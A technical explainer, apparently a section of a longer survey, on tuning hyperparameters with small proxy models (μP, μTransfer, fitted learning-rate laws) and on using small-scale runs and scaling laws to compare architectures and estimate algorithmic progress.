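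PBT could save considerable elapsed time. Xu and colleagues had found the tuned hyperparameters by hand over a series of trial runs, each of which had to wait for earlier results. PBT did most of that tuning from the poor starting point within one training period, although the researchers still had to choose sensible ranges for it to search.

They also tested whether the benefit came only from finding better fixed hyperparameters. On a benchmark that mixes mathematics, science and programming, they combined the final configurations of a PBT population into one and used it for eight new independent runs. These runs did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBT. One reason may be that PBT changes hyperparameters during training. On the puzzle benchmark, the learning rate rose early and then fell, while the number of attempts at each problem tended to increase later.

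Doubling the population to 16 raised the highest test score on the puzzles from 79.4% to 81.0%. That comparison used one population of each size and scored each by its best single evaluation of any member, which favours the larger one because it has more chances of a lucky result.

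## Tuning on a small model and reusing the settings on a large one

The search methods described so far all train several copies of the model the laboratory wants to tune. If one run of that model fills the whole cluster for two months, the laboratory can only train one copy at a time, and a search with ten full runs would take 20 months. *μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls tuning at the scale of modern large models infeasible. Laboratories instead tune a small proxy model, which they can train many times in parallel, and use the results to set the large model's hyperparameters.

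The best settings for a small model often work poorly on a large one. Maximal update parametrisation (μP) rescales the large network so that the small model's settings stay close to optimal. The alternative is to measure how the best settings change with model size and fit a formula to the results.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network trained very badly or not at all at the narrowest network's best rate.

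Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) computes a weighted sum of its *n* inputs, where *n* is the width. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √*n*. Standard initialisation gives the weights a variance of 1/*n*, which keeps the sum about the same size at any width.

The changes made during training don't cancel in this way. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, and it tends to move them all in directions that push the sum the same way. If the inputs are about 1 in size, one step changes the sum by about

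*n* × η.

With η = 0.001, that is about 0.26 at width 256 and 8.2 at width 8,192.

Dividing the whole network's learning rate by its width would fix the hidden layers but make the embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token, train too slowly. The network looks up these vectors without summing over the width, so a step changes each entry by about the learning rate η however wide the model is. Yang and colleagues say this conflict between layers is why a very wide model with standard scaling, even at its best single learning rate, does worse than a μP model.

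### Scaling each layer separately

μP scales each type of layer so that a training step has about the same effect on its output at any width. For a target *m* times as wide as the proxy, the rules for Adam are:

| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden | Divide by *m* | Divide by *m* |
| Output | Divide by *m*² | Divide by *m* |

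The effect of a step on the hidden layer is proportional to *n* × η, so the layer's learning rate has to fall as *n* grows. The output layer also sums over *n* units, so its learning rate has to fall too. Its starting weights need an extra reduction because training pushes each hidden unit in a direction that depends on the sign of its output weight. These contributions add up across all *n* units, so each weight has to be about 1/*n* in size, with a variance of 1/*n*².

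Suppose the proxy has a width of 256 and the target is twice as wide. The proxy uses a learning rate of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.0625 for the starting weights in both its hidden and output layers.

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Hidden learning rate | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Hidden starting weights (standard deviation) | 0.0625 | 0.0442 |
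| Output learning rate | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Output starting weights (standard deviation) | 0.0625 | 0.0313 |

One step changes a hidden unit's sum by about 256 × 0.004 = 1.02 in the proxy and 512 × 0.002 = 1.02 in the target. The researcher tunes a single learning rate on the proxy, then uses the rules to convert it into a rate for each layer of the target. With μP, the best learning rate for the image classifier stayed the same from width 128 to 8,192.

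μP also changes how attention is scaled in transformers, the networks behind most language models. To set how much one token draws on another, a transformer takes the dot product of two vectors of length *d*, the query and the key. Standard models divide this product by √*d*. μP divides it by *d* because training makes the two vectors correlated, and their product then grows in proportion to *d*.

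### The first μTransfer experiments

Yang and colleagues used the name μTransfer for the procedure of setting up the target model in μP, tuning a smaller version of it, and copying the settings to the target. They first tested it on translation. The same compute was enough to train either five random configurations of a 40-million-parameter target or 64 configurations of a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions of each search, the median BLEU score was 35.33 and the lower quartile 35.27 with the proxy, compared with 35.00 and 33.62 with direct tuning. Copying settings from a small model without μP made training diverge. When both searches had the same number of configurations, direct tuning was slightly better at first, but the gap disappeared as the number grew.

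The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and was a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI. The proxy had 40 million parameters and a width of 256, compared with 4,096 for the target. The team sampled six hyperparameters at random and trained the proxy 467 times, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. The target trained on 300 billion tokens. Since the compute for a run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the search took

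40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

of the target run's compute, which the paper rounds to 7%. As in any random search, all 467 runs could have gone at once. If the cluster that trained the target had also run the search, it would have needed about 7% of the target's training time, or somewhat more because very small models often use GPUs inefficiently.

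Only the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights affected the results much. The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original hyperparameters, and its benchmark scores were close to those of the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the comparison run mistakenly used an older method of encoding word positions, and the tuned model had to train at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the usual one. The experiment therefore showed that settings from a model 168 times smaller could work well, but it didn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

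The paper also reported that settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, did not transfer well, and that transfer was unreliable from proxy models below a minimum size, for example a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, put the practical minimum width at about 500 and note that μP doesn't guarantee the best settings for the target model.

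### Fitting a formula instead

To fit a formula, researchers find the best learning rate for several model sizes *N* and amounts of data *D*, usually with standard initialisation and one learning rate for the whole network. They then fit a power law such as

η* = *c* × *N*^(−*a*) × *D*^(−*b*).

The best batch size can have a similar formula. The project that trained more than 3,700 language models measured how both change with scale.

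Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, reduced the number of runs needed by predicting some of the results. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, so only some of the parameters are active for any one token. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train models with 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters at seven learning rates each, on about 120 billion tokens.
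2. Fit each run's loss as a function of the data seen so far, and extrapolate it to 500 billion tokens.
3. For each model size and amount of data, fit a quadratic curve to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate, and take its lowest point as the best rate.
4. Fit the power law to these best rates.

The second step needs fewer runs because the learning rate stays constant after warm-up, so one run gives the loss for many amounts of data. The fitted exponents were *a* = 0.22 and *b* = 0.35. Doubling the model size therefore lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. Every run used a batch size of 4 million tokens, so the formula doesn't show how to change the batch size.

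The 28 small runs use much more compute than the GPT-3 search. If compute is estimated as total parameters times tokens, they would take about 90% as much as training a 12-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. A laboratory could reuse the formula for larger models, but with less confidence the further it extrapolates.

### How the two approaches compare

Zhou and colleagues tested both approaches on target models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. For μTransfer, they tuned the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights on a 2-billion-parameter proxy. They used published rules to adjust for depth, weight decay and training length as well as width.

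The fitted learning rate gave better benchmark results for both targets throughout training. After a final stage in which the learning rate decayed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, against 42.2% with μTransfer. On CMMLU, a similar set in Chinese, it scored 42.8% against 40.6%. These are modest differences between single models, although they all favor the fitted learning rate.

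One possible explanation is that newer architectures need μP less. Yang and colleagues found that the attention products grew out of control in wide models with standard scaling. Zhou and colleagues saw no such growth in their models, which use QK-Norm, a layer that rescales queries and keys before they are multiplied. When they left QK-Norm out of the calculation, the growth reappeared. They also tuned a separate learning rate for each of four parts of the network, but the gain over a single rate was negligible.

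The comparison is strong evidence against relying on μTransfer by default for models like these, but it covers only one family of architectures and one kind of learning-rate schedule. It also tested μP together with several other rules, any of which could have caused the worse result.

### When a small search is worth it

Even if the best learning rate converges as models get wider, it may do so too slowly for a small proxy to be useful. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) compares how quickly two gaps shrink as width *n* grows. The gap between the best loss at width *n* and the best loss at infinite width shrinks as *n*^(−α), and the distance between the best hyperparameters at those two widths shrinks as *n*^(−β).

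Since the loss is roughly quadratic near the optimum, copying settings from width *n* costs about *n*^(−2β). Transfer is "fast" if this cost shrinks faster than the loss gap, which means

β > α/2.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this is also the condition for transfer to use compute more efficiently than a grid search at full size. For *h* hyperparameters and a run that costs *n*², the loss gap achievable with total compute *F* shrinks as

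*F*^(−2α/(*h*α + 4)) with direct tuning, and
*F*^(−α/2) + *F*^(−2β/(*h*β + 2)) with transfer.

When α = 1/2, β = 1 and there are six hyperparameters, the gap shrinks as *F*^(−1/7) with direct tuning and as *F*^(−1/4) with transfer. Halving the gap therefore takes 128 times the compute with direct tuning and 16 times with transfer. If β were 1/4, transfer would have no advantage.

μP does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell whether a point lies outside a sphere, a task that needs a very wide network. The best learning rate kept drifting as the network grew, and the estimated β was only about α/2. On another artificial task, the best rate jumped at width 8,192, after narrower networks had given no sign that it would.

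Transfer worked much better on a small language model trained with Adam. The best learning rate at width 128 was almost exactly right at width 2,048, even though the loss kept improving with width. To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues split each update into the directions that changed the loss most and the remaining directions. The main directions produced most of the improvement and behaved almost identically at every width. The remaining directions accounted for the better results of wider models, but their contribution depended little on the learning rate near its best value. The best learning rate for a narrow model can therefore also suit a wide model that performs much better.

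This evidence is qualitative, and the result depends on the optimiser. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the improvement was spread over more directions, and the learning rate tuned at width 128 performed noticeably worse on wide models than the best rate for those models. A laboratory that changes its optimiser would have to check again whether its settings transfer.

### The embedding layer's share of the benefit

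In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested which of μP's rules matter. Their standard version divides every layer's learning rate by the width. μP differs from it in four ways: the embeddings' learning rate, the normalisation layers' learning rate, the output layer's starting weights, and the scaling of attention. They tried all 16 combinations on language models with widths from 128 to 2,048.

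They compared the combinations on how well a simple formula predicted the loss, how much an error in the learning rate would matter at larger widths, and how low the loss would eventually get. The standard version was close to μP on the last two measures, but its training was unstable and its prediction error was about three times that of μP. Keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant, with no other change, made the standard version match μP on all three measures. Lowering that rate in a μP model made training unstable again.

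The timing also mattered. When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed the embedding layer early in a μP run, the model only partly recovered and finished with a loss about 0.1 to 0.2 higher. It is still unclear why a layer that learns too slowly should make the rest of training unstable.

A laboratory using standard scaling might therefore get most of μP's benefit by changing one learning rate. However, the rules interact. Changing only the attention scaling made transfer less robust, whether that meant adding μP's rule to the standard model or removing it from the μP model. The experiments used models of up to about a billion parameters, one dataset, a fixed depth and one random seed per configuration.

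The result is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a separate embedding rate made almost no difference. Their models covered a narrower range of widths and had a different architecture, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Training length and batch size

A proxy run is usually shorter than the target run as well as smaller. The GPT-3 team chose its learning rate in runs of at most 16 billion tokens and used it in a run of 300 billion, after finding similar best settings at 4 and 16 billion. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, found that the best learning rate changes with training length. Their rule divides the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which tokens increase, and adjusts weight decay and Adam's other settings to match. By this rule, the GPT-3 team should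 have cut its learning rate by more than three quarters. The team searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, so it could easily have missed a twofold shift in the best rate between 4 and 16 billion tokens.

Zhou and colleagues' formula reduces the learning rate less than the square-root rule does. For 20 times as many tokens, it multiplies the learning rate by 0.35 rather than 0.22. The two studies used different learning-rate schedules, so both could be right. But Zhou and colleagues used the square-root rule in their μTransfer runs, which might explain part of μTransfer's disadvantage.

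A similar rule applies when the batch size changes. If the batch is four times as large and the total data stays the same, Mlodozeniec and colleagues double both the learning rate and the weight decay. A lab can then tune with small batches that fit on one GPU and use large batches to spread the target run over many GPUs.

### Depth and separate settings for each part of the network

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model adds more terms. Yang and colleagues found that most settings transferred across depth in one common type of transformer, but the best scale for the starting weights did not. Later versions of μP multiply each layer's contribution by *m*^(−α), where *m* is now the large model's depth divided by the small model's, and α is an exponent chosen between 0.5 and 1. With α = 1, doubling the depth halves each contribution. Mlodozeniec and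 colleagues found that the best learning rate transferred across depth with α set to either 0.5 or 1, although earlier work had reported problems at 0.5.

Their rules also made it practical to tune many more hyperparameters. Using a model with 50 million parameters, they tuned the learning rate, weight decay, starting weights and Adam's settings separately for 13 types of component. With the best settings shared across all components, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. When they copied both sets of settings to runs with about 600 times the compute, the separate settings still gave a 1.32-fold speedup. Zhou and colleagues found no gain from separate settings, but they varied only the learning rate, for four parts of the network.

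Random search was very inefficient for this problem because small changes could make training diverge. The team used an evolutionary search instead, which tries variations on the best configurations so far. This search has to wait for earlier results before it can choose new configurations, but those results come only from small models.

### Weight decay and mixture-of-experts models

The usual version of AdamW (Adam with weight decay) multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. μP lowers η in wide hidden layers, so it also weakens the decay unless λ rises to compensate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that learning rates transferred poorly in longer runs without this compensation, which it describes as a central reason why transfer works in practice. The test used models of up to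 a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

Kalra and Barkeshli's results suggest a smaller role for weight decay. Their most stable models transferred well without it, and adding it did not fix the unstable ones. Weight decay made the loss easier to predict, but it also made the eventual loss worse when all models trained for the same number of steps. When they instead increased the data in proportion to model size, which is closer to how laboratories train large models, the eventual loss was hardly any worse, but errors in the learning rate did more harm. They could not find a fully satisfactory rule for scaling weight decay in this setting.

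The original μTransfer experiments did not include mixture-of-experts models, so later researchers had to extend the rules to them. Zhou and colleagues ran the largest test of those extensions covered here, and μTransfer did worse than their fitted formula. They did not test whether the formula also works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, or how far beyond 12 billion parameters either approach remains accurate.

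## Comparing architectures and algorithms on small models

Laboratories also use small models to choose between designs, such as two network architectures or two optimisers. This requires more from the small runs than tuning does, because the design that performs better at small sizes must also perform better at large ones. Researchers therefore train each design at several sizes, fit a scaling law to each design's results and compare the curves.

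### A formula for the loss

The most widely used scaling law gives the loss of a well-tuned model as

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from limited model size, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate all five constants from finished runs.

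Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised this form in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reproduce their constants: *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. With 20 tokens per parameter, they give the following losses. (The units are per token, so the numbers are not comparable with bits per byte.)

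| Parameters | Tokens | Floor | From model size | From data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 680 million | 1.69 | 1.12 | 1.38 | 4.19 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The floor makes up 40% of the loss at 34 million parameters and 87% at 70 billion, so small runs mostly measure the two terms that shrink with scale.

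The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations. Minimising the loss for a fixed *C* gives

*N* ∝ *C*^(*b*/(*a*+*b*)) and *D* ∝ *C*^(*a*/(*a*+*b*)),

so if *a* and *b* are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published different advice in 2020. They found that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of data only as *C*^0.27. With 100 times the compute, a laboratory following Kaplan would make its model 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing each about tenfold. Several laboratories followed Kaplan's advice and trained very large models on too little data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a compute budget typical of 2023, switching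 to Hoffmann's split gave the same benefit as having 3.7 times as much compute.

Much of the disagreement came from choices that distort results for small models. Kaplan's team left the embedding layer out of its parameter count. That layer makes up most of a very small language model but little of a large one, so the team's count rises faster than the true total as models grow. This makes the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

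Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested this explanation with a simulation. (Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann's team trained.) They assumed that Hoffmann's formula was correct and used it to generate learning curves for 20 models, the smallest with 790 non-embedding parameters and the largest with 1.58 billion, which was the range that Kaplan's team had studied. When they fitted these curves with Kaplan's way of counting, they got an exponent close to 0.73. Kaplan's team could therefore have got its result even if Hoffmann's formula was correct.

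In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by training real models with a compute budget close to Kaplan's. They traced the gap to the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the learning-rate warm-up, and hyperparameters that needed separate tuning at each model size. A warm-up of fixed length, for example, takes up a much larger share of a short run than of a long one.

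A later survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found that many scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

### Hundreds of configurations for each size

*Small-Scale Experiments* argues that such laws fail mainly because researchers don't tune small models thoroughly enough. Its team trained language models of seven sizes on educational web pages. They fitted the law to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used those with 67 and 134 million to make decisions during the project, and kept the largest size, 268 million, for the final test.

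The team drew configurations at random over seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Each of the four smallest model sizes had between 826 and 934 configurations, while the largest had 64. Every run used 32 tokens per parameter. They saved the model at each eighth of the run, then trained each saved copy a little further with a falling learning rate. One configuration thus gave finished results for eight amounts of data without eight full runs.

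To see how much tuning mattered, they refitted the law to smaller searches:

| Configurations per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | None visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate |

With the full search, the law predicted losses at 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. Other choices mattered less. All six ways of counting parameters that the team tried gave a reasonable law. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, who asked how to divide a compute budget rather than how well a law predicts loss. Lowering the learning rate before measuring the loss cut the squared prediction error by 98%, but the law was recognisable even without this step.

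The number 256 depends on the search ranges. The learning rate could take any value from 0.00001 to 0.1, and ranges this wide make good configurations rare. A team that already knows roughly which settings work could try fewer configurations. But a new architecture may need different settings from the established one, so its results are the most likely to suffer from a small search.

### Why small models are harder to tune

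The share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A search of four configurations therefore has a 28% chance of finding at least one that close for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A short search tends to overstate the loss of small models more than that of large ones, which can make the loss seem to fall faster with size than it does.

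The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, also fell from about two to one as models grew. This greatly reduces the number of runs needed to approach the best loss, by the *M*^(−2/γ) rule. More parameters clearly lowered γ, while more data had little effect. However, the team restricted γ to at least one, so an estimate of exactly one may only mean that the fit reached that lower bound. The result could also change under μP, which the team did not test.

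A formula that predicted the loss of any configuration at any size would remove the need for a new search at each size. The team tried several such formulas, but none worked consistently. At 268 million parameters, the best formula's squared error was more than 300 times that of the scaling law, although the formula had the harder task of predicting the loss of many configurations instead of only the best one. The team therefore tunes each size separately.

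### What a thorough search costs

If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with a billion parameters then costs as much as

- 64 runs with 134 million parameters,
- 1,024 runs with 34 million, or
- 65,536 runs with 4 million.

By this arithmetic, training 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes takes about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run. A laboratory with enough GPUs could do all 1,024 runs in parallel and finish within a few days. The smallest model, with 4 million parameters, trains in under an hour on one GPU, and the largest of the four, with 34 million, uses 64 times as much compute.

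Many university groups can tune small models thoroughly. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports that academic comparisons of architectures are often limited to one small size, whereas companies widely use scaling laws to predict the loss of larger models. A comparison at one size can't show whether the gap between designs grows or shrinks as models get larger. A university group may therefore learn more from many tuned runs at several small sizes than from a few runs at the largest size its compute allows.

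### Loss as a stand-in for capability

Researchers ultimately care about what a model can do, but scores on many tasks are hard to predict from small runs. On some tasks, models show no progress until they reach a certain size. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites an earlier study that found performance improved predictably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks.

The team avoids this problem by comparing designs on pretraining loss, the loss from the main stage of training on general text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) had found that models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even when their size or architecture differs. If so, a design that reaches each loss with less compute also reaches each capability with less compute, even if nobody can predict which capabilities come with a given loss. This relationship breaks when the training data changes.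 The finding also covers only pretraining. In the DPO experiments on preference training, validation loss predicted benchmark scores poorly.

The relationship may be weaker between very different kinds of network. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) discusses linear models, which replace the transformer's attention with a running summary of the text, so compute grows only in proportion to the text's length. In an earlier comparison, most linear models with 1.3 billion parameters scored about as well as transformers on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Yet linear models that match or beat transformers on such tests can't reliably retrieve information from a passage of only 500 tokens. These results are benchmark scores, not losses, but they show that a single measure can miss an important difference between designs, so a laboratory comparing such networks should test retrieval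 directly.

### A test case with a known answer

The *Small-Scale Experiments* team tried its method on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle, which is where to put a transformer's normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values passing through the network to keep them at a steady size. If *x* is the input to a sublayer *F*, the two options are

- post-norm: Norm(*x* + *F*(*x*)), and
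- pre-norm: *x* + *F*(Norm(*x*)).

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which needed careful tuning to train well. Researchers introduced pre-norm in 2018, and an influential 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. In 2020 a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm gives better-behaved updates at the start of training, and it became the usual choice. Its advantage is greatest in deep networks, which take a lot of compute to test.

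The team trained 128 pre-norm configurations at each of three model sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters). Post-norm was harder to tune, so they trained 511, 512 and 128 post-norm configurations at those sizes, respectively. The whole experiment took about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. They fitted a law to the results from the two smaller sizes and checked it on the largest.

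Before comparing the curves, they checked whether the comparison could be misleading. The noisy quadratic model fitted both designs, which suggests that each search had found the region around its best configuration. This region contained a smaller share of the configurations for post-norm than for pre-norm. Pre-norm became much easier to tune as models grew, while many post-norm configurations remained stuck at a poor loss. Both designs followed the same relationship between loss and accuracy on several multiple-choice tests, so loss was a fair basis for comparison. The scaling law predicted the 134-million-parameter results very well for pre-norm and reasonably well for post-norm.

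Pre-norm had the better scaling curve across the sizes the team trained. This agrees with current practice, but the team knew the accepted answer when it designed the test. The result shows that small runs contain the relevant evidence, but gives less indication of how well researchers would interpret it for a new design.

### Why forecasts fail far from the data

When the team extended the post-norm and pre-norm curves to much larger models, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if they assumed each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they assumed a shared floor.

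For example, suppose a laboratory tests designs X and Y at two compute budgets. The losses are 5.00 and 4.00 for X, and 5.20 and 4.15 for Y. The laboratory fits a floor plus a power law to each design's losses, first with a floor of 1.7 for both designs, then with floors of 1.9 for X and 1.5 for Y.

| Relative compute | X, shared floor | Y, shared floor | X, separate floors | Y, separate floors |
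|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 5.00 | 5.20 | 5.00 | 5.20 |
| 10 (measured) | 4.00 | 4.15 | 4.00 | 4.15 |
| 100 | 3.30 | 3.42 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| 100,000 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.34 | 2.20 |

Both assumptions fit the measurements exactly. Even at 100 times the compute, their predictions for each design differ by only about 0.02, which imperfect tuning could easily hide. At 100,000 times the compute, they predict that different designs will perform best.

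A shared floor makes sense if *E* reflects only how unpredictable the text is, because it should then be the same for every model trained on that text. Gundlach and colleagues use a single floor of 1.9 for this reason, and separate fits to their three types of network all gave floors close to that value. But an architecture that can't represent some pattern in the text at any size would have a higher floor, and small runs provide little evidence on whether that is so. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

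The effect of measurement errors on the prediction also grows with the distance extrapolated, even if the floor is known. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the scaling law into a straight line, so the prediction for a large model is a weighted sum of the measurements at the small sizes. The weights below come from the standard formula for fitting a line, with sizes that double at each step.

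| Predicted size | Weight on 4 million | Weight on 8 million | Weight on 17 million | Weight on 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 268 million | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 8.6 billion | −2.6 | −0.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

If the measured gap above the floor is 1% too high at 34 million parameters, the predicted gap is about 1.6% too high at 268 million and 3.1% too high at 8.6 billion. The same error at 4 million makes the predictions too low. The smallest and largest models measured have the most influence on the predictions, so they need the most careful tuning.

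The team used these weights to work out how to divide a search between model sizes. The best plan has many runs at the smallest size, where each run uses little compute, but uses most of the total compute for a few runs at the largest. A size near the middle of the range needs very little tuning. The team has not yet tested the plan in practice.

### Inventions whose benefit grows with scale

Some researchers doubt that small experiments can identify the most valuable inventions. Their evidence comes from estimates of past progress in compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a total gain of 22,000 for language models between 2012 and 2023. This figure is uncertain, and according to Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, different assumptions can change some such estimates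 nearly tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the total by testing the main inventions of the period on small models. At about 10^15 operations, these gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models raised this to 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then measured how the gains changed with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. The LSTM is a recurrent network that was the leading design for language before the transformer. For each architecture, they tested eight learning rates at eleven widths in short runs and fitted a formula for the best rate. The whole set of final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. With a floor of 1.9, the fitted losses were:

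| Network | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067) |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089) |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093) |

Because the transformer has a larger exponent, its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. An LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.089/0.067), or about *C*^1.33, to match an older transformer trained with compute *C*. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage, which is about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and nearly 30-fold at 10^17. Most improvements made to the transformer since 2017 barely changed the exponent, so they help by about the same factor at every scale.

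Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a large training run in 2023, gives the following gains.

| Change | Gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split of compute | 352 |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help about equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the change of architecture and the change in how laboratories split their compute account for 88% of this total. Better data or untested inventions might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and Ho's estimate.

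The total is very sensitive to the exponents. Widening or narrowing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% produces totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10^16 operations held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better hyperparameters could narrow the difference between the architectures or change how they scale. Little research has been done on scaling LSTMs, and the team tuned only the LSTMs' learning rate at each width. The finding that a few inventions account for most of the measured gain is more secure than the estimate of the gain's size.

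The list of inventions whose advantage grows with compute may be too short. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from these models grows with compute. The estimated gain is sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one study and twentyfold at 10^20 in the other.

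### Josephson's evidence from one small model

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) divides inventions into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help only with a lot of compute. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms to the compute-dependent group.

His team reviewed successive models from several families, including GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek, then tested some of their features on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5: layer normalisation, a newer method of encoding word positions, and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the full paper by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, reports that the compute-dependent features either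 did nothing for the small model or slightly harmed it. Josephson contrasts this result with the transformer's gain, which he puts at 10 to 50 or more at large scale.

These tests used only one model size, so they couldn't show that any feature's benefit grows with scale. The team relied partly on published work to decide which group each feature belonged to. One of its main examples, multi-query attention, reduces the memory that attention needs, which matters most when large models generate text. Training loss would not reveal that benefit at any size, but a laboratory could measure or calculate the memory reduction without training a large model. The small model showed no improvement partly because the team measured its loss.

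Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Josephson quotes, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that algorithms have continued to improve even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that the experiments laboratories call small have grown, and may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced GPUs. He thinks experiments of this size are often large enough to identify compute-dependent inventions. He thereby concedes that researchers don't need to test every idea at full scale, but leaves open how small the tests can be.

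### How much better tuning would solve

The transformer, the most important example in this debate, shows that small runs can reveal an advantage that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected its larger scaling exponent using models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A laboratory in 2017 could in principle have done the same if it had trained both architectures at several sizes and tuned them well, but it could not have estimated with any precision how valuable the transformer would become.

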